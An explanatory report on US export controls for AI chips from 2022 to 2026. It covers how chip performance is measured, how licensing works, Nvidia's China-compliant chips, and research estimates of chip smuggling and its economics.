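# AI chip export controls and the growth of large training clusters

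## How AI computing power is counted and how exports are licensed

AI chip export controls are US rules that require companies to get a government license before shipping the most powerful AI processors to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has written and enforced them since October 2022. Over the same period, AI developers have gone from training models on thousands of chips to building single sites that draw close to a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

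This history raises two questions. Do tighter controls and larger buildouts make it more rewarding to smuggle chips into China? And how have performance limits for chips, thresholds for computing power, and estimates of how many chips exist shaped each new rule? Answering either question requires knowing what officials and analysts count and what a license does.

Governments count computing power partly because it is much easier to control than training data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasoning: large training runs need physical sites that outsiders can detect from their power use, governments can withhold the chips, and anyone with the right records can add up the operations.

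### Operations and total processing performance

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally developed for computer games. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the core of AI work is multiplying grids of numbers, and that a GPU does many of those multiplications at once.

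The basic step in AI computing is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. By industry convention, it counts as two operations. In 2017 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, began adding circuits that do many of these steps at once. The first version multiplied two 4-by-4 grids of numbers and added a third grid in one tick of the chip's clock. Each of the 16 numbers in the result takes four multiply-accumulates, so the circuit performs 64 per tick, or 128 operations.

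Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. A number held in 8 bits takes half the space of one held in 16, and a chip can usually process about twice as many of them per second. "Operations per second" therefore means little until one knows the bit length. US rules deal with this through a measure called total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

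TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

The 2 turns multiply-accumulates into operations, so in practice one takes the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet and multiplies it by the bit length.

The TPP of Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip in this field, is easy to miscalculate. Nvidia's datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, marked with an asterisk. According to a rounded version of the same table from NVIDIA (2024), the starred figures assume "sparsity" and fall by half without it. Sparsity is a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros in data where at least two of every four values are zero. BIS counts only the "dense" speed, without this shortcut, which is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The dense 16-bit speed gives the same TPP, since about 989.5 × 16 is also 15,832. The datasheet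 also lists 1,979 as the starred 16-bit speed, and multiplying that figure by 16 gives double the true TPP.

When a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. At 64-bit precision, which scientific computing often needs, the H100 performs 67 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 4,288. That is below 4,800, one of the thresholds in the 2023 rule, but the arithmetic used for AI gives the H100 a TPP more than three times that threshold.

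TPP measures only the peak arithmetic performance of a single chip. It does not account for memory or chip area, though BIS has a companion measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area.

Analysts who add up the chips of a whole company or country tend to use a different unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, defines one H100e in its *AI Chip Sales* dataset as the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI computing capacity sold worldwide up to early 2026 at more than 15 million H100e.

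Epoch AI calls the H100e an imperfect proxy because it is based on specifications on paper. The clearest gap is memory, since a chip can't reach the speed on its datasheet if data arrives from memory too slowly. Nvidia's H200 counts as exactly one H100e because its peak arithmetic speed is the same, even though it has more and faster memory and does many jobs quicker. The problem is growing. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while the rate at which they can read from memory took more than three years to double.

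The choice of bit length can also change a policy estimate considerably. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that if China received no American chips through export or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. The multiple depends on whether one rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips by their 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

### Training clusters

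A training cluster is a set of AI chips linked to train one model together. The links matter about as much as the chips. In a common arrangement, each group of chips processes different training examples and calculates how the model's parameters (its internal numbers) should change. The groups must combine these changes before the next step can begin, and a large training run has many thousands of steps. If combining them is slow, every chip in the cluster sits idle until it is done.

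Chips must also exchange data because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 H100s before counting the other data that training keeps in memory. Developers therefore split the model across many chips, which must constantly pass intermediate results to one another.

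Chips must be connected to form a cluster, and some connections are much faster than others. NVLink, Nvidia's connection between H100s, carries 900 gigabytes a second, counting both directions, compared with 128 for the standard PCIe connection in ordinary servers. Sending 140 gigabytes one way, the corrections for a model of 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, would take about 0.3 seconds over NVLink and 2.2 seconds over PCIe. Real systems divide and overlap these transfers, so the actual delays are shorter, but the sevenfold difference remains.

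Training runs have their own measure, the total number of operations from start to finish. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days contain 7,776,000 seconds. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the calculation needs a discount. At 40% of peak, a working assumption rather than a measured value, the total is:

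100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

At 30% of peak, the run would use 2.3 × 10^26 operations. Either way, it far exceeds the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which, Ansari notes, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

Other thresholds apply to the cluster instead of the training run. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required reports from cloud companies with clusters above 10^20 operations a second and networking above 100 gigabits a second. The example cluster peaks at 9.9 × 10^19 operations a second at 16 bits, just under the computing threshold, and at twice that rate at 8 bits, well over it. TPP avoids this ambiguity because it multiplies operations per second by bit length, which gives the same figure at both precisions.

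A developer with fewer chips can train for longer, but only up to a point. The same run would take 900 days on 10,000 H100s and almost 25 years on 1,000. A thousand smuggled chips can run existing models for customers or train small ones, but they cannot complete this run in a useful time.

### How an export license works

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, each with a code, such as 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. An exporter looks up the code, then checks the destination and the buyer. If that combination needs a license and no exception applies, the exporter must apply for one, and BIS decides together with other agencies. The same requirement covers "reexports", which are shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A distributor in Singapore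 can therefore break US law by selling a server to another company in Singapore without a required license.

The most important destinations here are in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that China includes Hong Kong for these purposes. Macau is not in the group, so the rules always use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau". In October 2023 the group had 21 members besides China, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.

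Whether an export needs a license depends on the buyer as well as the destination. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restates that exporters also need a license when the buyer has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent company, in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The requirement therefore still applies when a Chinese company takes delivery through a subsidiary in Malaysia, though the company could evade it by hiding who owns the subsidiary.

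The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to AI chips throughout as "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, because an executive order substituted those words for "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI".

Most of these chips have never been in the United States. Nvidia designs them, and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, produces them. US law covers them through a foreign direct product rule. According to the law firm Cleary, such rules extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad directly from US technology or software, or made in a plant whose major equipment is itself a product of US technology or software. Chip factories everywhere depend on American tools, and BIS has told companies to presume that at least one was used to make any given chip. US jurisdiction therefore depends on how a chip was made, and would apply even if the designer,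 the factory and the buyer were all foreign.

A chip can be subject to US export regulations without needing a license. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept that scope in November 2026. For example, a chip that TSMC ships to a French company for its own use is covered but ordinarily needs no license.

When an exporter needs a license, the outcome depends heavily on the review policy, which sets officials' starting position. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the application unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way. Officials can still approve an application despite a presumption of denial or reject one after case-by-case review. For friendlier destinations, the 2023 rule used a presumption of approval.

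*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect that January, allows case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, if the exporter ships them from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS gives the H200 as an example. The H100 is also below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes a second. But license applications for the H200 face a presumption of denial if a dealer reexports the chip to China from a third country, or if the customer is a Chinese company's data center in Southeast Asia.

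To qualify for case-by-case review, an applicant must also certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, that an independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before export, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received a million units, the ceiling for China and Macau is 500,000, and it rises as US shipments grow. An application without the certification faces the presumption of denial.

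The wording affects whether companies apply. BIS expected the January change to bring in about 100 more applications a year, reasoning that companies are more willing to apply when refusal is not the default.

### Four sources of computing power

A Chinese company that wants to train or run AI models can get computing power in four ways, and the controls affect each differently.

It can lawfully import chips that BIS has licensed or chips too weak to need a license. The supply depends directly on where the performance limits are set.

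A Chinese buyer can also buy domestic chips, mainly from Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. These sales do not depend on US export licenses, but China's limited ability to manufacture advanced chips restricts them. IFP expects Huawei's output to remain well short of Chinese demand even at its peak, and concludes that American chips sold to China would add to the country's total computing power instead of replacing local production. On that view, Huawei can fill only part of the shortage that a tighter rule creates, which leaves unmet demand that smugglers can supply.

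Smuggling usually happens through diversion, in which a buyer in a permitted country orders the chips and someone redirects them to China. The chips then enter a gray market. Chinese law does not prohibit selling them there, so the legal risk falls mainly on people outside China. The licensing check happens before shipment, but Ansari argues that the controls rest on the assumption that a chip's location and user can be confirmed after the sale, and that they include no way to do this.

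Finally, the company can rent computing power abroad. Its engineers in China send their work over the internet to chips in a data center in Malaysia, for example, so no chip enters China. This remote access was the largest gap in the controls for years, until BIS limited it in November 2026. Renting and smuggling are nominally separate routes, but one supplier can be involved in both. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

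## October 2022 to October 2023: performance limits and the chips redesigned to meet them

Before October 2022, the US government restricted Chinese supercomputing largely by naming organizations that American companies could not supply without a license. The rule that took effect on October 7 restricted chips based on their performance, regardless of who in China was buying them. Exporters needed a license to send these chips to China, and most applications faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that Chinese policy deliberately breaks down the barriers between civilian and military research, so sellers often can't tell which goods will end up in a weapons program. The agency was worried about nuclear and hypersonic weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance.

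Officials at a Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) briefing that month said the new chip category also triggered existing license requirements for Russia. They planned to propose the limits in 2023 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls.

### A test with two limits

A chip needed a license only if it reached both of the following limits, which Del Sozzo and colleagues set out in their study of Nvidia's data center chips:

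- a TPP of 4,800 or more, the measure of peak arithmetic speed
- a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more, adding up all connections in both directions

Traffic between a chip and its own memory did not count toward the bandwidth limit. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for large clusters, only just reached both limits. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The newer H100 was well over both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and links that carry 900 gigabytes a second.

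By slowing the links between chips, the transfer limit seemed likely to make chips unsuitable for large training clusters while leaving them useful for ordinary work. Training a large model depends on those links at every step, but running a small model on one chip barely uses them.

BIS was still interested in this idea a year later, when it asked the public for technical proposals along the same lines. Its example was a product containing up to 256 AI chips with fast links to one another, but with data entering or leaving the product at no more than one gigabyte a second. At that speed, the 140 gigabytes of corrections for a model of 70 billion parameters would take 140 seconds to leave the product, compared with 0.3 seconds over NVLink.

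The 2022 limit was hundreds of times looser than that, and it applied to the wrong links. In a typical cluster of the time, NVLink joined the eight chips inside a server, and a separate network joined the servers at roughly 50 gigabytes a second per chip in each direction. A limit of 600 gigabytes a second affected the connections inside each server but not the network between servers.

BIS also set a limit for whole systems. Exporters needed a license for items going into a Chinese "supercomputer", which the rule defined as a system capable of 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second, or twice that at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s reach the 64-bit figure. One company warned that a Chinese operator could buy a smaller system and quietly upgrade it later. BIS replied that sellers had to consider what they learned in the normal course of business, but that it did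 not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China. By October 2023, BIS was asking whether ordinary commercial data centers were starting to meet the definition.

### The A800 and H800

Nvidia soon had a chip that complied with the limits. According to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*, the A800 was essentially an A100 with slower links, and a company spokesperson said that customers could not program it to exceed the US limit. TechSpot's *Nvidia H800 faces potential China export ban as US strengthens rules* reports that the link speed was cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then slowed the H100's links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result as the H800. Intel released a compliant version of its AI chip, the Gaudi2.

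A chip needed a license only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could choose which one to stay under. Slowing the A100's arithmetic by 4% would have been enough, but the H100 would have needed a 70% reduction to get below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia slowed the links between chips instead, so the H800 kept the H100's full TPP of 15,832. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia also weakened the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for AI.

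A rough calculation suggests that the H800's slower links lengthen training only slightly. Suppose 1,000 chips train a model with 70 billion parameters and process 4 million tokens (pieces of text) in each step. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a step needs 1.7 × 10^18 operations. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s or H800s finish the arithmetic in about 4.2 seconds. Sending 140 gigabytes one way takes 0.3 seconds over the H100's links and 0.7 seconds over the H800's. Even if no transfer overlaps with the arithmetic, the H800 cluster takes only about 9% longer per step. Real training moves more data, particularly when developers split each layer of a model across several chips, so the slowdown can be larger. But engineers can work around much of it in software. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained on a few thousand H800s and, as Del Sozzo and colleagues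 describe, reorganized how the chips shared the work to make up for the slower links.

Chinese buyers evidently thought the chips were good enough. TechSpot reported that companies such as Alibaba had ordered the A800 in large quantities. BIS had predicted that the 2022 rule would lead to 1,700 additional license applications a year, but it received fewer and did not explain why. Buyers who could get an A800 or H800 without a license had little reason to apply for one, though the presumption of denial would also have discouraged applicants.

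### The October 2023 rule

BIS announced its revision on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later. It had concluded that chips not covered by the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the chips that were covered. *All In* (2023), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, notes that it was unusual for a regulator to change its limits so much within a year.

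The transfer limit went. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out that Nvidia had designed its China chips around exactly this parameter, and CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, from another Washington think tank, calls it too easy to game. (One of BIS's published replies to industry states that the agency kept the transfer limit, but the control itself contains none.)

Without the transfer limit, a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a data center chip under the strictest controls. This change covered the A800 and H800, but a company could still, in principle, divide the H100's design into four small chips with a TPP of 3,958 each and sell all four freely.

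BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, the TPP per square millimeter of silicon. A scaled-down version of an advanced chip has a low TPP but the same high density. Only silicon with modern three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding cheaper, older silicon.

The Bureau of Industry and Security combined the two measures in two tiers. The upper tier covers a chip with either:

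- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more

The lower tier covers a chip with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

The October 2023 rule kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 for chips of any density and added a threshold of 1,600 for chips that are dense enough. CSIS describes this as a cut from 4,800 to 1,600, which is only partly right. An administration official quoted by Export Compliance Daily called the result a "bright line", since exceeding either the performance or the density limit was now enough. Strictly, a small chip that exceeds the density limit is covered only if its TPP is also at least 1,600.

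Splitting an H100 into four chips would not avoid the controls, because each chip would be above the TPP floor of 1,600 and have a density of about 19, which puts it in the upper tier. At that density, every chip has to stay below the floor, so replacing one H100 would take ten chips, plus the extra packaging and connections they need. The rule allows a higher TPP for less dense chips, which use more silicon for the same work. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 falls below a density of 1.6 only if its silicon covers more than 1,500 square millimeters, almost twice the area of an A100.

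Applications to send upper-tier data center chips to China face a presumption of denial. For lower-tier chips, BIS created a license exception that requires the exporter to notify the agency before shipping to China and gives officials 25 days to review the sale and refuse it. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year. The exception also covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that companies neither design nor market for data centers, such as powerful gaming chips. Gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt altogether, because BIS did not want the limits to cover ordinary consumer products as those products got faster.

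### More countries and foreign subsidiaries

BIS now extended the 2022 license requirement for AI chips, which had focused on China, to the countries it lists for national security concerns, missile proliferation or US arms embargoes, apart from a few that also appear on its lists of close partners. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam were among the additions. The agency wanted to keep chips from reaching China through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to Chinese AI. It did not aim to stop sales to those countries, and applications for countries without an arms embargo had a presumption of approval, so the rule mainly let officials see who was buying.

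This rule also introduced the worldwide license requirement for buyers with a Chinese parent company. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and operating data centers abroad. But Singapore and Malaysia stayed off the country list, so a seller there needed a license for a Chinese-owned customer but ordinarily not for a local one.

BIS also gave chip factories a warning sign. If a customer from an affected country orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory packaged next to the processor), the factory should presume it needs a license until it finds out otherwise. A factory can count transistors more easily than it can work out the TPP of a customer's design.

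### Three chips under both tests

The table shows the results of both tests for three Nvidia chips. The densities are based on the silicon areas Nvidia gives, which are 826 square millimeters for the A100 and 814 for the other two.

| Chip | TPP | Transfer rate (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | License: reaches both limits | License: upper tier |
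| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | No license: transfer rate too low | License: upper tier |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No license: TPP too low | No license: outside both tiers |

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule, and the chip falls just outside that rule's limits. Its TPP is 32 points short of 2,400, the level at which a chip with its density would enter the lower tier. A chip with a TPP above 1,600 also enters that tier if its density is at least 3.2, but the H20's density is 2.9. Nvidia made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 and switched off much of the processing. Density is calculated over the chip's whole area, including the disabled parts, so this lowered the density as well as the TPP.

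With the transfer limit gone, Nvidia could also let the H20 send data between chips at the full 900 gigabytes a second, more than twice the H800's rate. Neither test limited memory, and the H20 launched with 96 gigabytes, which it reads at about 4,000 gigabytes a second. The H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads it at 3,350 gigabytes a second.

The H20's fast memory and limited processing power suit it much better to running a model than to training one. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which the H20 can read 57 times a second and the H100 about 48 times. For a single user, the H20 can therefore generate tokens faster than the H100, despite having only 15% of its processing power.

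Serving many users at once changes the picture, because the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for everybody. Every user adds two operations per parameter. The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 74 for every byte it reads, so its arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous users. The H100 can handle around 295 before that happens. (Both figures leave out the stored text of each conversation, which the chip must also read.)

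Training is an extreme version of the crowded case. The chips process thousands or millions of tokens together, so their arithmetic speed determines how long the work takes. The 90-day run on 100,000 H100s described earlier would take about 600 days on the same number of H20s. The 2023 rule therefore slowed Chinese training much more than it slowed the use of finished models.

### How large a gap the controls create

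Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the effect by comparing the highest TPP among Nvidia's chips with the highest that Nvidia could sell under each set of limits. The top American chip in their comparison, the B300 from 2025, has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits and 23.6 times that of the best allowed under the later ones. The study dates these later limits to January 2025, but they are the October 2023 limits, which the 2025 rule carried over. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200, the ratio fell back to 3.54 because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, the best chip allowed under the 2022 limits.

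In late 2023, an H100 had only 6.7 times the TPP of an H20. The ratio grew to 23.6 because Nvidia's best chips kept improving while the limit stayed the same, which made the limit stricter every year. Part of the increase, however, comes from how TPP is measured, because the B300 reaches its TPP of about 56,000 only with 4-bit numbers, which developers use mostly for running models.

The H20 is cheaper than the B300, so the gap in performance per dollar is also smaller, at 5.16 times. TPP leaves out memory, which is the H20's strength, so the 23.6-fold gap in TPP overstates how far behind a Chinese company would be in running models for its customers.

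### What the industry objected to

BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule, many of them about its complexity. One company said that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or stop lawful sales to be safe. Others pointed out that the industry had no agreed definition of an "operation", so two engineers could classify the same chip differently. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand but accepted the point about definitions, and responded with a precise formula for TPP in the 2023 rule.

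Companies also asked for more time before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. It gave companies 30 days before most of the 2023 rule took effect, but made few other concessions on timing.

The bigger dispute was over who would benefit from the controls in the long run. Commenters argued that sales to China pay for American research, that foreign customers would redesign their products to avoid American parts, and that Chinese suppliers would replace American ones. BIS acknowledged that the controls might create an opportunity for Chinese suppliers, but said it had targeted key goods that China needed and did not make itself. One commenter added that Chinese military systems mostly use older, domestically made chips. BIS answered that the most advanced weapons, such as hypersonic missiles, need advanced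 chips, as do the supercomputers used to design them.

Later evidence supports BIS on chip supply, at least for now. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite production forecasts that put Huawei's output at 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and 2.2% in 2027, but they doubt that the advantage will last. They compare the controls with Britain's attempt to keep its textile machinery from the United States and continental Europe, an attempt that failed well before Britain abandoned it in the mid-nineteenth century.

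A compliant chip takes time and money to design, and Rhodium Group notes that any company making one for China now had to account for the risk that BIS would change the limits again once it saw the chip.

### Did the rule replace workarounds with smuggling?

On one account, the 2023 rule closed a lawful workaround and created a smuggling trade in its place. This is plausible because the rule widened the gap between smuggled and lawful chips. While the H800 was legal, a Chinese company that bought a smuggled H100 got faster links but no more processing power for AI. Once the H20 was the best lawful option, the smuggled H100 offered 6.7 times the processing power. Matching 1,000 H100s for training would take almost 6,700 H20s, plus the servers and electricity to run them. After the 2022 rule, one commenter had warned BIS that pressure on China to keep up would grow as foreign chips improved,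 and that China might explore every viable path.

Lawful workarounds continued alongside evasion after the October 2023 rule, because Nvidia could sell the H20 until the US government began requiring a license for it in April 2025. Evasion had started before the rule, and BIS cited diversion through third countries as a reason for issuing it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had also increased demand for AI chips worldwide, independently of the controls.

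The rule also changed what counted as a violation. Under the 2022 rule, a seller could generally supply H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for a data center there, without a license. From November 2023 the seller needed a license, so some of the later illegal trade may consist of sales that would have been legal a few months earlier.

The gray market grew in the months after the H800 disappeared, but the supply of H100s outside China was also growing, which gave smugglers more chips to divert. The H800's disappearance would be a more likely cause if the price or number of smuggled chips had jumped soon afterward.

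## Late 2023 and 2024: the forecast of more smuggling and the market that appeared

One week after BIS announced the October 2023 rule, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald published *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper forecast how many restricted chips smugglers could bring into China. Their best guess for the number smuggled in all of 2023 was only a few hundred, possibly the low thousands, when a single leading AI lab used tens of thousands.

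They had little evidence. Vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China had told Reuters that small numbers of A100s were easy to get, and a video on Chinese social media showed someone testing four H100s. Three weeks earlier, Grunewald and Aird (2023) had reviewed the same evidence in *AI chip smuggling into China*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, and gave a range of 25 to 5,000 smuggled chips for the year. Grunewald and Aird attributed most of the smuggling to a general shortage. They guessed that almost nobody would smuggle A100s and H100s if China could get enough A800s and H800s. Less than two weeks after their paper was published, BIS restricted the A800 and H800 as well.

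### Why they expected more smuggling

CNAS gave three reasons to expect larger and better organized smuggling:

- As AI became more capable, the Chinese government, military and companies would want the best chips more.
- Under BIS's fixed limits, the gap between lawful and restricted chips would keep widening, since the computing power that a dollar buys was doubling about every two years.
- The number of restricted chips in the world would grow quickly, which gives smugglers more to divert.

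Only the widening gap depends on where BIS sets its limits. Rising demand and a growing supply of chips would increase smuggling under almost any ban.

The forecast was that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if people linked to China made a concerted effort. It was based on simulations of two routes, which Grunewald and Aird describe in detail. On one route, shell companies in several countries each buy around 100 chips a year from Nvidia's distributors, relabel them as unrestricted goods and ship them to China. On the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company in a country such as Indonesia or Thailand. The company orders in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, rents out some of the chips as cover and sends the rest to China.

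For the cloud route, Grunewald and Aird assumed that about two such companies would operate at a time, each buying 8,000 chips a year and diverting 80% of them, with 2% lost on the way:

2 × 8,000 × 0.80 × 0.98 ≈ 12,500 chips a year

Their simulation drew each of these numbers from a range and produced a median of 14,000 chips for 2025, with a 95% range of 900 to 210,000. The shell company route had a median of 1,500. After allowing for the chance that smuggling is harder than it looks, they settled on an estimate of 5,500 chips for 2025.

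The CNAS forecast was higher, with a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025). The two forecasts came out within a month of each other and shared an author, yet their central figures differ by more than a factor of two. Neither figure deserves much weight. CNAS itself said the results mainly showed that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

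### A registry and random inspections

CNAS wanted to keep smuggling down to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one AI lab needs. The main obstacle was that BIS had no reliable way to know where exported chips were supposed to be. CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips and their owners, along with random inspections.

The number of inspections needed is surprisingly small. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of the million restricted chips outside the United States, or 1%. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is where it should be. The chance that every check misses the problem falls to 10% after:

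ln(0.10) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 229 checks

Repeating this every six months would take about 460 checks a year, which CNAS rounded to 500. Owners would mail each selected chip to a US government office at short notice, and anyone who couldn't produce it would face an investigation. CNAS estimated the cost at about $11 million a year.

The method finds missing chips only if they are in the registry. Grunewald and Aird point out that smugglers could buy chips inside the United States through a shell company and ship them out under a false label, leaving no record that a restricted chip was exported.

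CNAS also suggested inspection programs run by Southeast Asian governments and a license or reporting requirement for large exports that would make sellers check their customers. It asked Congress for about $57 million a year in additional funding for BIS, including the cost of the registry.

### What a smuggler stands to gain

A simple model helps to show why a tighter rule might encourage smuggling. For one shipment:

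expected profit = R − C − T − (s × R) − (p × F)

Here R is the resale price in China, C is the purchase price, and T is the cost of transport and cover, such as shell companies. The chance of seizure is s, the chance of prosecution is p, and F is the penalty. A seizure costs the smuggler the full resale price, because the formula already subtracts the purchase price.

A tighter rule raises R when it removes a lawful alternative, as the October 2023 rule did with the H800. It has little effect on C, which depends mostly on the world market, although a smuggler who can no longer buy in one country may have to pay a middleman in another. T may rise for the same reason, but not by much. Grunewald and Fist note that a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up.

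The chance of seizure, s, and the chance of prosecution, p, depend mainly on how many inspectors and investigators work on smuggling. A rule can increase p somewhat by making more sales illegal, as the 2023 rule did for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The penalty, F, can be large. Grunewald and Fist calculate that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million.

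The reward for smuggling can therefore rise as soon as a rule takes effect, but the risk rises only if the government also spends more on enforcement. In 2024, BIS had $55 million to enforce its controls on all goods, and one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers moving 100,000 chips a year would make a gross profit of about $900 million, more than 16 times that budget.

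### Two reported deals

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes a table of smuggling cases from court documents and press reports. For two of them, it gives both a resale price and the chips' value at the manufacturer's price, which can stand in for the purchase cost.

Ignoring transport costs and penalties, the expected profit is zero when the chance of seizure is 1 − C/R. For the smaller deal, that is 1 − 50/103, or about 51%.

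| Chips | Assumed purchase cost | Resale price | Profit if nothing is seized | Seizure rate that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | $50 million | $103 million | $53 million | 51% |
| About 4,800 | $180 million | $230 million | $50 million | 22% |

The break-even seizure rates of 51% and 22% differ mainly because of the assumed purchase costs, which are $25,000 a chip in the smaller deal and $37,500 in the larger one. Epoch AI counts each chip in both deals as equal to one H100, and the resale prices are close, at about $51,500 and $47,900 a chip. If the smaller deal's chips had also cost $37,500 each, its break-even rate would have been 27%. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips typically sold for 1.3 times the list price, which gives a break-even rate of 23%. A break-even rate of about a quarter is therefore a safer general estimate than a half.

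The $103 million may not be a final resale price either. It comes from *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, a New York Times investigation by Swanson and Fu, who saw a message in which a trader and his supplier arranged the delivery for that sum. If this is what the trader paid, the $53 million went to people further up the supply chain, and his own profit was in addition to that.

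Grunewald and Aird estimate that shipping costs well under a dollar a chip, but that the full extra cost of the shell company route is about $4,700 a chip once staff and offices are included. Including that cost lowers the break-even rate from 51% to 42% for the smaller deal and from 22% to 12% for the larger one. The cloud company route costs only about $580 a chip because it spreads its expenses over many more chips.

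The actual risk of seizure was probably much lower than any of these rates. Grunewald and Aird assumed that smugglers would lose about 2% of chips in transit to inspection, damage or theft. They cite a rule of thumb that officials inspect about one shipping container in ten, and note that customs officers are not trained to tell restricted chips from unrestricted ones. A 2% loss reduces the expected return on the larger deal by $4.6 million, compared with a $50 million profit. But a 12% loss, their upper estimate, would eliminate that profit if the smuggler also paid $4,700 per chip in other costs.

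Penalties are harder to include because the risk of punishment varies among the people involved. A $200 million fine would, on average, cancel a $50 million profit if the chance of paying it were 25%. But a trader in Shenzhen is largely out of reach of American prosecutors. A broker in Malaysia or a salesperson at an American server company runs a greater risk, and would presumably want a larger share of the profit.

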